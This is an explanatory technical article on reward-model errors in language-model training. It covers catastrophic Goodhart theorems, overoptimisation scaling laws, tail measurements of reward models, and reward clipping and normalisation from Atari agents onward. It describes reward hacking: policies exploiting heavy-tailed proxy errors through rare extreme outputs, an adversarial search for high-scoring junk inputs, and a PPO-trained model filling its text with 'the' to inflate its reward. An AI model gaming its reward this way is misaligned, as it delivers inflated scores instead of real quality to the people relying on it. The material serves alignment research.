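# Clipping, transforming and penalising reward scores when the proxy's errors can be extreme

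## Proxy scores, their errors and three kinds of defence

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good the response is. Developers of large language models use these scores in the later stages of training, where reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until its responses score higher. They also use them without further training, to pick one response out of several. Because the scores are an imperfect proxy for quality, both uses also favour responses whose scores are too high by mistake. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the reward such a response can receive. Whether these methods work depends a good deal on the kind of errors the reward model makes.

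Let U be the proxy reward, the score that the procedure optimises, and let V be the true value, how good the response really is by the standard behind the proxy. The error X is the gap between them, so that

U = V + X.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the response's true value and X is the proxy's error. A positive X is an overestimate. U is needed because nobody observes V directly for every response.

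*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), sorts the sources of reward scores into reward models fitted to preference data, rule-based checks such as unit tests or a match with a known answer, and language models prompted to act as judges. All three can err. For example, a test suite can pass a wrong program. The theory of these errors starts from the fitted reward models.

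### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons between responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the standard method. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter model on all the pairs within each ranking.

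To get from "this one is better" to a number, the researchers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. The difference between two scores is thus the log odds of the preference. Equal scores mean a coin flip, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Fitting consists of adjusting the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with y_w the winner and y_l the loser of each recorded comparison.

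The logistic curve flattens quickly. A score lead of 5 predicts a win 99.3% of the time and a lead of 10 predicts one 99.995% of the time, so distinguishing them would take a very large set of comparisons. Preference data are therefore much more useful for deciding which of two similar responses is better than for determining how high an excellent response should score.

Preference data determine the scores only up to a constant C(x) for each prompt, because only score differences enter the formula. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt, and subtracting 4 from every response to another, changes none of the predicted preferences. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that such shifts also leave the best policy unchanged in the usual training objective, so they are harmless in plain training. They matter when a method depends on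 the absolute score. For example, a cap at 5 is strict for a prompt whose scores are around 4 but irrelevant for one whose scores are around −6. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had the same problem when combining several reward models, because the minimum or median of the models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own C(x). They added a small term to the fitting objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

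The InstructGPT researchers shifted all scores by the same amount so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero, but this leaves the offsets between prompts unchanged. A centred reward removes them by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt, which cancels C(x).

### What optimisation does with the scores

A language model defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, which in reinforcement learning goes by the name of policy. Training starts from a base policy π₀ and looks for a policy π that maximises

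E_π[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses from π, and it measures how far the new policy π has moved from the base policy π₀. The coefficient β controls how strongly the penalty discourages this movement. The penalty is used because the reward model was trained on responses resembling those of the base policy, so its scores are less trustworthy elsewhere.

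This problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(U(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve the formula for U and put the result back into the objective. What remains is β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*), and since a KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when the two distributions coincide, π\* is the best choice. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over all possible responses, so real training approaches π\* by gradient steps. Rafailov and colleagues instead turned the formula around and derived direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves with no separate reward model.

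If U = V + X, the weight on a response becomes π₀ · exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so a point of error X raises the weight as much as a point of true value V. With β = 0.5, an overestimate of 7 points multiplies the weight by e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is enough to cancel base odds of one in a million.

Best-of-n involves no training: it draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its divergence from the base policy grows slowly with n. It is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so a defence that transforms them with a strictly increasing function doesn't change which response it picks. Such a transformation can change the KL-penalised policy, because exponential reweighting also depends on the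 size of the gaps between scores. A hard cap affects both methods because it creates ties.

### Selecting on the score selects for error

Suppose that V and X are independent and both follow normal distributions. Then the expected true value of a response with proxy reward u is

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this and interpret it as selection pressure going partly into value and partly into error, in proportion to their variances. If both have mean 0 and variance 1, a response with a score of 4 has on average a true value of 2 and an error of 2. Halving the error's standard deviation changes these averages to 3.2 and 0.8. The expected value is below the score in both cases, but in this model it always rises with the score, so selecting harder for a high score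 never lowers it.

Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT work, in place of human judgement. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised a language model against each proxy by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is called overoptimisation, where further optimisation raises the proxy reward while true value stalls or falls.

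With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty coefficient). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, so its fit there was a real prediction. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score available at a given divergence; it acted like stopping the training early, though the researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

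One of their prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 responses, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Of 100 responses, the top-scoring one was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall in gold score appears only in averages over many prompts. The pothole's gold score also illustrates a limit of the experiment, which measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not any gap between the gold model and human intent.

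The normal model predicts no downturn, so at least one of its assumptions must fail. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if the longer answer was always better in the training pairs, the proxy may reward length itself, and optimisation then produces answers that are longer than is useful.

Later work found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, so removing the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score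 that best-of-n reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Increasing the comparisons five-hundredfold, from 600 to 300,000, raises that square root by only about 40%. Their theory derives the same law, but it assumes normally distributed rewards and so leaves out extreme values.

### How extreme, and how persistent

The tail of a distribution is the part far from its centre. The tail of the error distribution matters because it determines how fast the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases. Kwa and colleagues define this as e^(tx) · P(X > x) growing without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. Otherwise the distribution is light-tailed.

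The normal distribution is light-tailed. With mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it yields a value above 5 about once in 3.5 million draws, and a value above 10 less than once in 10²³. A Pareto distribution with P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x ≥ 1 is heavy-tailed. It yields a value above 5 once in 125 draws and a value above 10 once in 1,000. Doubling the threshold always makes exceeding it 8 times less likely. A model that reads texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs and so a highest score, which rules out a heavy tail in the strict mathematical sense. In practice, what matters is whether the errors behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that optimisation can reach.

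When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, the most likely reason is that one of them is extreme. Similarly, when a score U is the sum of a normal value and a Pareto error, a very high U probably comes from an ordinary response with an enormous error, whereas if both terms were normal, both would probably be high. Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty does not rule out high scores from ordinary responses with enormous errors.

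A proxy's errors vary in size and, separately, in whether they recur. Noise is drawn afresh with each label or scoring, and it averages out with more data. Persistent error is tied to the response, so scoring the same response again gives the same wrong score. Both kinds of error can have light or heavy tails, so "noisy reward" covers several problems, though people often treat it as one.

Disagreement among labellers is light-tailed noise, because one mistaken vote between two responses can do only limited damage. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Aouad and colleagues simulated such noise by drawing labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them. The slow growth with the number of comparisons persisted, with a slightly looser fit. A trading program that is rewarded for a single day's profit has heavy-tailed noise, because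 financial returns have heavy tails and one lucky day can outweigh all the others in the record. Luck varies from day to day, so averaging eventually works if the mean is finite, but it may take a great many days.

A moderate bonus for length or confidence is a persistent, light-tailed error. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and scoring them repeatedly would not expose the problem. The same lecture mentions responses that repeat rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and so exploit artefacts of the reward model's training. If a few such strings score far above anything else, and extreme scores become rarer only slowly as they increase, the error is both persistent and heavy-tailed. Optimisation does most damage with this kind of error, because once the search finds such a string,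 it can get the high reward every time.

Noise in the labels can also become persistent error. A trained reward model is a fixed function, so it repeats the errors it learned from labelling mistakes each time it scores the same response. Training on more labels would have reduced these errors, but scoring the response again doesn't. Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold score as the winner, so their labels contained no randomness, yet overoptimisation still appeared.

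### Three kinds of defence

The simplest defence changes the reward scale. Clipping replaces every reward above a limit with the limit itself, and smoother transforms such as a sigmoid make each further point of proxy reward count for less than the one before. Neither requires knowing which responses have wrong scores, and clipping requires only a choice of limit. Another approach trains an ensemble of reward models to score the same response and subtracts a penalty where they disagree, on the assumption that separately trained models make different mistakes. A third replaces the estimate with a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus a margin chosen so that the true value is unlikely to lie below the result. The margin is wide where there is little data about a response, so that response needs a higher estimate to be preferred. Calculating the bound requires a statistical account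 of how wrong the reward model could be.

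## Why a KL penalty does not hold back heavy-tailed error

Reinforcement learning on a reward model usually includes a KL penalty as a safeguard. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty cannot stop a policy from exploiting the reward model's errors when those errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies then get an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy, although their responses are on average no better than the base policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The KL penalty therefore doesn't remove the need for clipping, ensembles or confidence bounds.

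### The proof

Theorem 1 is about distributions of scores rather than language models. Suppose Q, the distribution of scores under the base policy, is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Then for any M, however large, and any ε > 0, however small, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and KL(P ‖ Q) < ε.

To construct P, we can assume without loss of generality that Q has mean zero, since we can shift the scores. Let c be a constant larger than M, let t be a threshold larger than c, and let q(t) be the probability that a score drawn from Q is above t. P raises this probability to c/t and lowers the probability of every other score by a common factor, so that the total remains one. Relative probabilities don't change among the scores above t or among those at or below t.

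The mean goes up because P has moved a probability of c/t − q(t) from scores whose average is below zero to scores whose average is above t. The gain is therefore at least

t · (c/t − q(t)) = c − t · q(t).

Since Q has a finite mean, t · q(t) goes to zero as t grows, which leaves a gain of at least about c.

The divergence is easy to calculate, because the ratio P/Q takes only two values:

KL(P ‖ Q) = (1 − c/t) · log[(1 − c/t) / (1 − q(t))] + (c/t) · log[(c/t) / q(t)].

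As t grows, the first term goes to zero, because 1 − c/t and 1 − q(t) both approach one. The second term is at most (c/t) · log(1/q(t)), because c/t is less than one. By definition, a heavy tail eventually exceeds e^(−at) for every a > 0, so once t is large enough, log(1/q(t)) is less than at and the second term is less than ac. Because a can be arbitrarily small, the second term also goes to zero. The divergence therefore goes to zero while the gain stays at about c or more.

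Suppose scores under the base policy follow a Pareto distribution with P(U > x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1. Their mean is 2, and the scores above any threshold t average 2t. Suppose also that the new distribution raises the probability of a score above t to c/t, with c = 10. With t = 1,000, that probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred. Those responses average 2,000, so the mean rises by about 20. The divergence is about 0.08 nats, less than half that of picking the better of two responses (0.19 nats). With t = 1,000,000, the probability rises from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. The mean again rises by about 20, but the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. Larger gains can also require very little divergence. With c = 1,000 and t = 1 billion, the mean rises by about 2,000 with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats.

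With a light tail, the same approach requires a large KL divergence. If P(U > x) = e⁻ˣ, then c = 10 and t = 1,000 give a gain of about 10 with a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and raising t doesn't reduce the divergence. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution, the same c and t give a divergence of about 5,000 nats, which keeps rising with t.

### From scores to policies

A language model generates tokens and has no direct control over scores. Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models by using the facts that token sampling is the only source of randomness in the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. The construction starts from the base policy's distribution over complete responses and multiplies the probability of every response scoring above t by one factor and that of every other response by another. Responses with equal scores keep their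 relative probabilities, so the divergence between the new and base distributions is the same for responses as for scores. The next-token probabilities of the reweighted distribution then define the new policy.

With such policies available, the objective E[U] − β · KL has no maximum for any β. The exact solution π₀ · exp(U/β) / Z is also undefined, because Z, the average of exp(U/β) under the base policy, is infinite when U is heavy-tailed.

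By Theorem 2, if a quantity such as true value V is light-tailed under the base policy, a bounded divergence allows only a bounded change in its mean, and the change goes to zero as the divergence does. If V is normal with standard deviation 1, a policy at divergence d can raise V's mean by at most √(2d), which is 0.4 for the policy at 0.08 nats and 0.017 for the one at 0.00015. The proxy reward rises by 20 in both cases, so almost all of the increase is error. This holds however V and X are related, since Theorems 1, 2 and 3 do not assume that they are independent.

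A policy of this kind would be hard to recognise. In the example with t = 1,000,000, it responds as the base policy does except once in 100,000 responses, so someone who read 1,000 responses would have about a 1% chance of seeing an extreme one.

Theorem 3 uses the average reward of each text. Noise with a mean of zero cancels in that average, however heavy its tail, so a policy cannot raise its expected reward by favouring texts that once scored high by chance. If a system's true value is light-tailed, the theorem is a concern only when the error is heavy-tailed and also persists across repeated scorings of the same text.

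The weak point is the logarithm in the KL divergence. Multiplying a response's probability by 10,000 costs only log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, weighted by how often the new policy gives that response. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace it with the Rényi divergence,

D_α(P ‖ Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^α], with α > 1,

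which charges for a power of the probability ratio. With α = 2, the Pareto manoeuvre with c = 10 costs about 4.6 nats at t = 1,000 and still costs 4.6 at t = 1,000,000. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on this divergence also limits the average proxy reward, provided the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants, for some θ > 0. Tails with θ < 1 are heavy, but a Pareto tail is heavier than all of them and lies outside the guarantee. For the tail 1/x², which has infinite variance, a policy that spreads the extra probability over many thresholds can still gain without limit when α = 2. In their experiments, Rényi penalties of higher order limited the inflation of extreme scores better than a KL penalty and kept the proxy closer to the gold reward. The theorem itself limits only how far U can rise, and leaves open how much of the rise is true value.

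### Light tails and independent errors

Theorem 4 gives the favourable case. Suppose that X and V are both light-tailed, that V has no upper limit, and that X and V are independent. Then as β goes to zero, the average true value of the optimal policy grows without limit. (The formal statement omits independence, but the accompanying discussion requires it. The tails must also fall faster than every exponential, or there is no optimal policy at small β.)

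For example, if the true value V and the error X are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1, the optimal policy raises the mean of each by 1/β, so halving β doubles the gain in true value. If the error's variance is larger, error accounts for more of the increase in proxy reward, but the mean of V still rises by 1/β.

Kwa and colleagues also study a system that accepts any response scoring at least a threshold t, and ask how E[V | U ≥ t] changes as t rises. Theorems 5 and 6 both require X and V to be independent.

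Theorem 5 assumes that the error X has a subexponential tail, which is a slightly stronger condition than a heavy tail. The sum of two independent draws then exceeds a high value about twice as often as a single draw does, because one extreme draw is enough. If the true value V has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than X, the average true value of the accepted responses falls to that of the base policy. Theorem 6 assumes that the error's tail falls so fast that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. The average true value then grows without limit, as long as V has a finite mean and no upper bound.

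The difference arises because a response with true value v passes the threshold t with probability P(X > t − v), and selection multiplies its weight by that amount. If the error is standard normal and the threshold is 10, a response with v = 3 is about 170 billion times as likely to pass as one with v = 0. With the Pareto tail 1/x², it is only about twice as likely to pass, and at a threshold of 1,000 it is only 0.6% more likely. When errors are heavy-tailed, raising the threshold therefore makes selection worse at separating good responses from ordinary ones.

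To rule out contributions from unusual values of V, the full proof of Theorem 5 splits the values into four ranges using a slowly growing boundary h(t). Values below −h(t) are too rare to matter. Between −h(t) and h(t), the error's tail is so flat that selection barely changes the distribution of V. Between h(t) and t − h(t), V and the error X would both have to be fairly large to reach the threshold, which is much less likely than one enormous error. Above t − h(t), V would have to reach the threshold almost by itself, which is also improbable because its tail is lighter.

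An exponential tail lies on the border between the two results. If the error X satisfies P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ, a response of true value v is eᵛ times as likely to be accepted as one of true value 0, however high the threshold. If V is standard normal, the average true value of the accepted responses settles at 1 as the threshold rises, rather than falling back to 0 or growing without limit.

The same pattern appeared when Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with independent true value V and error X, for n from 1 to 65,536 and with 100 trials per setting. V followed a normal distribution or a Student t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. Its standard deviation was twice that of the error, except for one error distribution with infinite variance. With normal errors, the chosen response's true value rose steadily with n. With lognormal or Student t errors, it rose and then fell. The decline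 began at an n between 100 and 1,000 in five of the six combinations, and near the end of the range in the sixth. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, true value never rose appreciably above zero.

Slow growth in the proxy reward does not prevent a loss of true value under best-of-n. Theorem 5 covers errors with tails like exp(−x^θ) for θ < 1, and with such errors even a slowly rising threshold eventually selects for error alone. This result and the simulations are relevant to a more optimistic argument by Zhang and colleagues, who argue that best-of-n does not suffer severe catastrophic Goodhart under the tails they study because the highest of n scores grows only like (log n)^(1/θ).

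### Light-tailed errors that depend on value

The independence assumption cannot be replaced with the weaker assumption that the proxy is right on average for responses of every quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true value, V, is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 for responses with V between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. This error is light-tailed and unbiased at every level of true value.

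If we accept only responses scoring at least 10, an excellent response passes only if V itself is at least 10, which has a probability of about 8 in 10²⁴. A response with V = 1 passes if its error is at least 9, or 4.5 standard deviations, which happens about 3.4 times in a million. Practically every accepted response is an ordinary one with a large error, and raising the threshold increases their share further. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the average true value as the threshold rises. Direct calculation gives 1, because a response with V close to 1 needs a smaller error than one with V = 0 and is about 12 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10. In either case the average true value stays bounded, whereas independent errors with the same variance would let it grow without limit.

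A reward model could plausibly judge very good and very bad answers accurately but be erratic about mediocre ones. A search for high scores would then return the mediocre answers the model overrates most, even if its errors were not heavy-tailed.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. One was an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the other was Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion.

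They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's scores were approximately normal. Starling's were harder to classify. They were skewed slightly to the right, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and an outlier in one plot could indicate a heavy tail.

Kwa and colleagues also used the Hill estimator, a standard tool for measuring tails. It takes the k highest values in a sample and averages log(uᵢ/u₍ₖ₊₁₎), the logarithm of each value's ratio to the (k+1)th highest. If the tail falls like 1/xᵃ, the estimate stays near 1/a as k varies over the top of the sample. For Starling on random tokens, the estimate was about 0.20 at the higher scores and fluctuated at the lower ones. They considered this consistent with a light tail. However, a stable 0.20 would correspond to a tail of about 1/x⁵, which is heavy, so this result does not establish whether the tail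 is light or heavy.

Random tokens are also a poor substitute for text written by a language model, and the theorems concern scores under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues therefore had Llama 2 7B-chat generate 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens. Starling's scores on these sequences were approximately normal but skewed left, and the Hill estimator did not stabilise, which is better evidence of a light tail than the results on random tokens.

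A sample of 16,000 is too small to show much about responses that occur once in a million. To find rarer ones, the researchers searched for high-scoring inputs to Starling with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, an adversarial attack method that uses the model's gradients to replace tokens step by step. After 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens, the best one scored 2.24, while Llama's ordinary responses averaged 0.33. Llama would produce that sequence with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that gave it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher. (The paper prints a gain of 0.026, but its own figures give 0.019.) Selecting only the top-scoring response in every 630,000 or so would produce the same KL divergence and raise the reward far more. The search did find unnatural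 text that scored well above average, but the score was too low and the text too improbable for the strategy in Theorem 1 to work. A stronger search might do better, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

Light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors, because adding a heavy-tailed error to an independent or light-tailed true value normally makes the sum heavy-tailed. They are not proof, because the tails of the true value V and the error X can cancel. For example, if a few responses are enormously valuable but the reward model gives them only a good score, V has a heavy upper tail and X has an equally heavy lower tail, while the score U is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation unusual. The extreme errors in this case are also underestimates, which make a policy miss excellent responses but do not reward it for bad ones.

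Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that their gold score fell under continued optimisation, which may seem odd if reward models have light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value are dependent, in that the features that push the score too high may also make the response worse. They leave open the possibility that better searches would find heavy tails in open reward models too, or that the OpenAI models in the earlier experiments had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

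These measurements date from 2024 and cover two fairly small models, and no later study appears to have repeated them on newer reward models. Zhang and colleagues remark that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on, so they created heavy-tailed rewards artificially in one experiment. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, applied a version of the Hill estimator to 1,024 responses for each of 500 prompts and found everything from light to heavy tails. But they first scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and by a heavy tail they mean that many responses score close to the maximum. A score with a maximum cannot be heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense, so the result does not show how extreme the errors can become. It does show that the distribution of scores differs a good deal between prompts, which is a reason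 to be careful with measurements that pool prompts.

### How training spreads the scores

The way reward models learn gives some reason to expect overly large scores. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace the problem to the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers in which the network summarises the prompt and response before scoring them. The score is the product of this vector h with a vector of weights W:

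r = W · h = ‖W‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where ψ is the angle between the two vectors and ‖·‖ is a vector's length, or norm. The Bradley–Terry loss always rewards a larger gap between the winner's score and the loser's, if only slightly once the gap is wide. In principle the gap can grow through W or through h. Hong and colleagues found that ‖W‖ stayed close to 1 throughout training, in models from two families and with four random seeds each. What grew was the distance between the hidden states of winner and loser. Its average and its spread both increased during training, and the distribution became more skewed towards large values.

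They conclude that excessive spread in the norms of the hidden states is the main source of overoptimisation. They use "overoptimisation" to mean that the reward model's accuracy keeps improving on the kind of data it was trained on but stalls or falls on new prompts, or on responses written by other language models. This fault in the reward model is narrower than a fall in the true value of a policy's responses, though it could well lead to one.

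As a remedy, Hong and colleagues add the square of the average reward across each batch of comparisons to the training loss. This term pulls the average towards zero. It resembles the term that Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues applied to each pair of responses, but acts on the whole batch. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, Hong and colleagues report a gain of more than 5% on difficult preference comparisons. A policy trained with the improved reward model wrote responses 40% shorter and won 7% more often on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares responses to instructions. The shorter responses suggest that the change reduced a bias towards length, which is a persistent but moderate error. Hong and colleagues measured the spread of the norms but did not estimate how fast the tail falls, so their results are compatible with either a light or a heavy tail.

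### Whether training finds these policies

Theorems 1 and 3 show that the catastrophic policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues stress that training may not find them. Many other families of policies also score well on the objective, and the details of training determine which of them a run approaches. The divergence could shrink towards zero, as in the theorems, but Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow, in which case true value might grow too.

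An optimiser has difficulty finding the policies in the theorem partly because it learns from responses that the policy being trained has produced. In the Pareto example, a score above 1,000 comes up once in a million responses from the base policy, so a run of 10 million responses would produce about ten at that rate. A score above 1,000,000 comes up once in a trillion, so the same run would almost certainly produce none. The theorem's policies with the smallest KL penalty are therefore the least likely to emerge, unless training can approach them gradually through responses with intermediate scores.

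Many developers adjust β during training to hold the divergence at a target value, which makes the problem worse. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, the frequency of its hacks and their severity. With the divergence fixed, making the hacks more severe raises the average score a great deal. In the Pareto example, a divergence of 0.08 nats allows 1% of responses to score above 1,000, which raises the average by 20. The same divergence allows about 0.66% of responses to score above 10,000, which raises the average by roughly 130. If it were used instead to improve a normally distributed true value with standard deviation 1, the average would rise by at most 0.4. The objective therefore strongly favours giving up quality so that more of the fixed divergence can go to hacks.

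Applying a sigmoid to the policy's average reward does not help either. Once the average is high enough for the sigmoid to be flat, the policy can improve only by reducing the divergence, which it can do by making its hacks rarer and more extreme. But the theorem no longer applies if each response's reward is bounded separately.

To test whether training could produce the effect at all, Kwa and colleagues deliberately added a heavy-tailed error to the reward. They trained Pythia 1B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and treated the score of a reward model, also derived from Pythia 1B, as the true value. The proxy reward was this score plus a heavy-tailed term based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more instances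 of "the" than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed 1 billion. The model learned to exploit the error gradually, because each additional "the" raised the reward. The failure was much more conspicuous than the rare hacks in the theorem. Kwa and colleagues did not clip the rewards. They note that clipping would have prevented the result, but that it can misrepresent the goal when true value is itself heavy-tailed, as with a stock-trading agent's profits.

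## A fixed cap on reward, from Atari agents to language models

Reward clipping became standard in reinforcement learning as a way to handle games with very different scoring scales, not as a defence against reward hacking. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained neural networks to play seven Atari 2600 games from screen pixels, with the same network design and settings for every game. The reward was the change in the game's score. Atari high scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). During training, Mnih and colleagues therefore replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. They evaluated the agents on the real scores.

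### One learning rate for every game

The network estimated the action value Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for a little less. Training compared each estimate with a target, which was the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and adjusted the network in proportion to the gap. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 makes the gaps about 1,000 times larger, so a learning rate that suits a game with small rewards makes the updates far too large in a game with large ones. Clipping kept the gaps on a similar scale, so one learning rate worked for all seven games.

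The group's 2015 paper in *Nature*, which made the deep Q-network (DQN) famous, clipped rewards to the interval [−1, 1] for the same purpose. The two rules are equivalent for Atari games because their scores change by whole numbers.

Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that clipping left their agent unable to distinguish large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet 25, but after clipping both are worth 1. An agent trained on clipped rewards in effect maximises how often it scores. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that this suits the design of many Atari games, so the results tend to be good. It suits Bowling badly, because knocking down one pin earns the same clipped reward as knocking down all ten.

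### Rescaling without a limit

To train on the real scores, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, developed a method called Pop-Art. It keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets, and trains the network to predict (Y − μ)/σ instead of the target Y. Multiplying the prediction by σ and adding μ gives the value in points again. Every change in μ and σ would shift all the values the network had already learned, so Pop-Art compensates in the network's last layer. If that layer computes w · h + b from the hidden state h, its new parameters are

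w_new = (σ/σ_new) · w and b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new,

which leaves every prediction in points exactly as it was.

Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that the absolute value of the normalised target can never exceed √((1 − k)/k), where k is the weight of the newest target in the running estimates. With k = 0.0001, the limit is about 100, however large the game's rewards are. This protects the network from a single enormous update, but it doesn't limit the reward. A strategy worth a billion points still has a value of a billion once the normalisation is undone, so the agent will choose it over everything else.

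Pop-Art did about as well as clipping on average across 57 games, and at least as well on 32 of them. The agents' behaviour differed more than their average scores did. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher than the clipped agent. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly for a large bonus and scored lower than the clipped agent, which shot at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to short-sightedness, since both agents were trained to maximise only rewards within the next dozen or so seconds.

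Later experiments confirm that normalisation can let agents learn from large rewards. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained single agents to play all 57 games. On unclipped rewards, the agent with Pop-Art reached a median of 101% of human performance, while the baseline stayed close to 0%. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), multiplying the rewards of a toy game called Catch by 1,000 cut a standard agent's score from 0.993 to 0.002. With Pop-Art, the score was 0.996.

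Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, compressed the action values instead of normalising them. Their function is

h(z) = sign(z) · (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

The function h turns 10 into about 2.4 and 100 into about 10. The network learns h(Q), and each update converts the next state's value back into points, adds the reward and compresses the sum again. If nothing in the game is random, this leaves the best policy unchanged, because h never reverses the order of two values. Randomness can change the best policy, because the average of compressed values differs from the compressed value of the average. A guaranteed 40 points compresses to 5.8, while an even chance of 0 or 100 has an average compressed value of 5.0, so the agent would take the 40 points even though the gamble averages 50.

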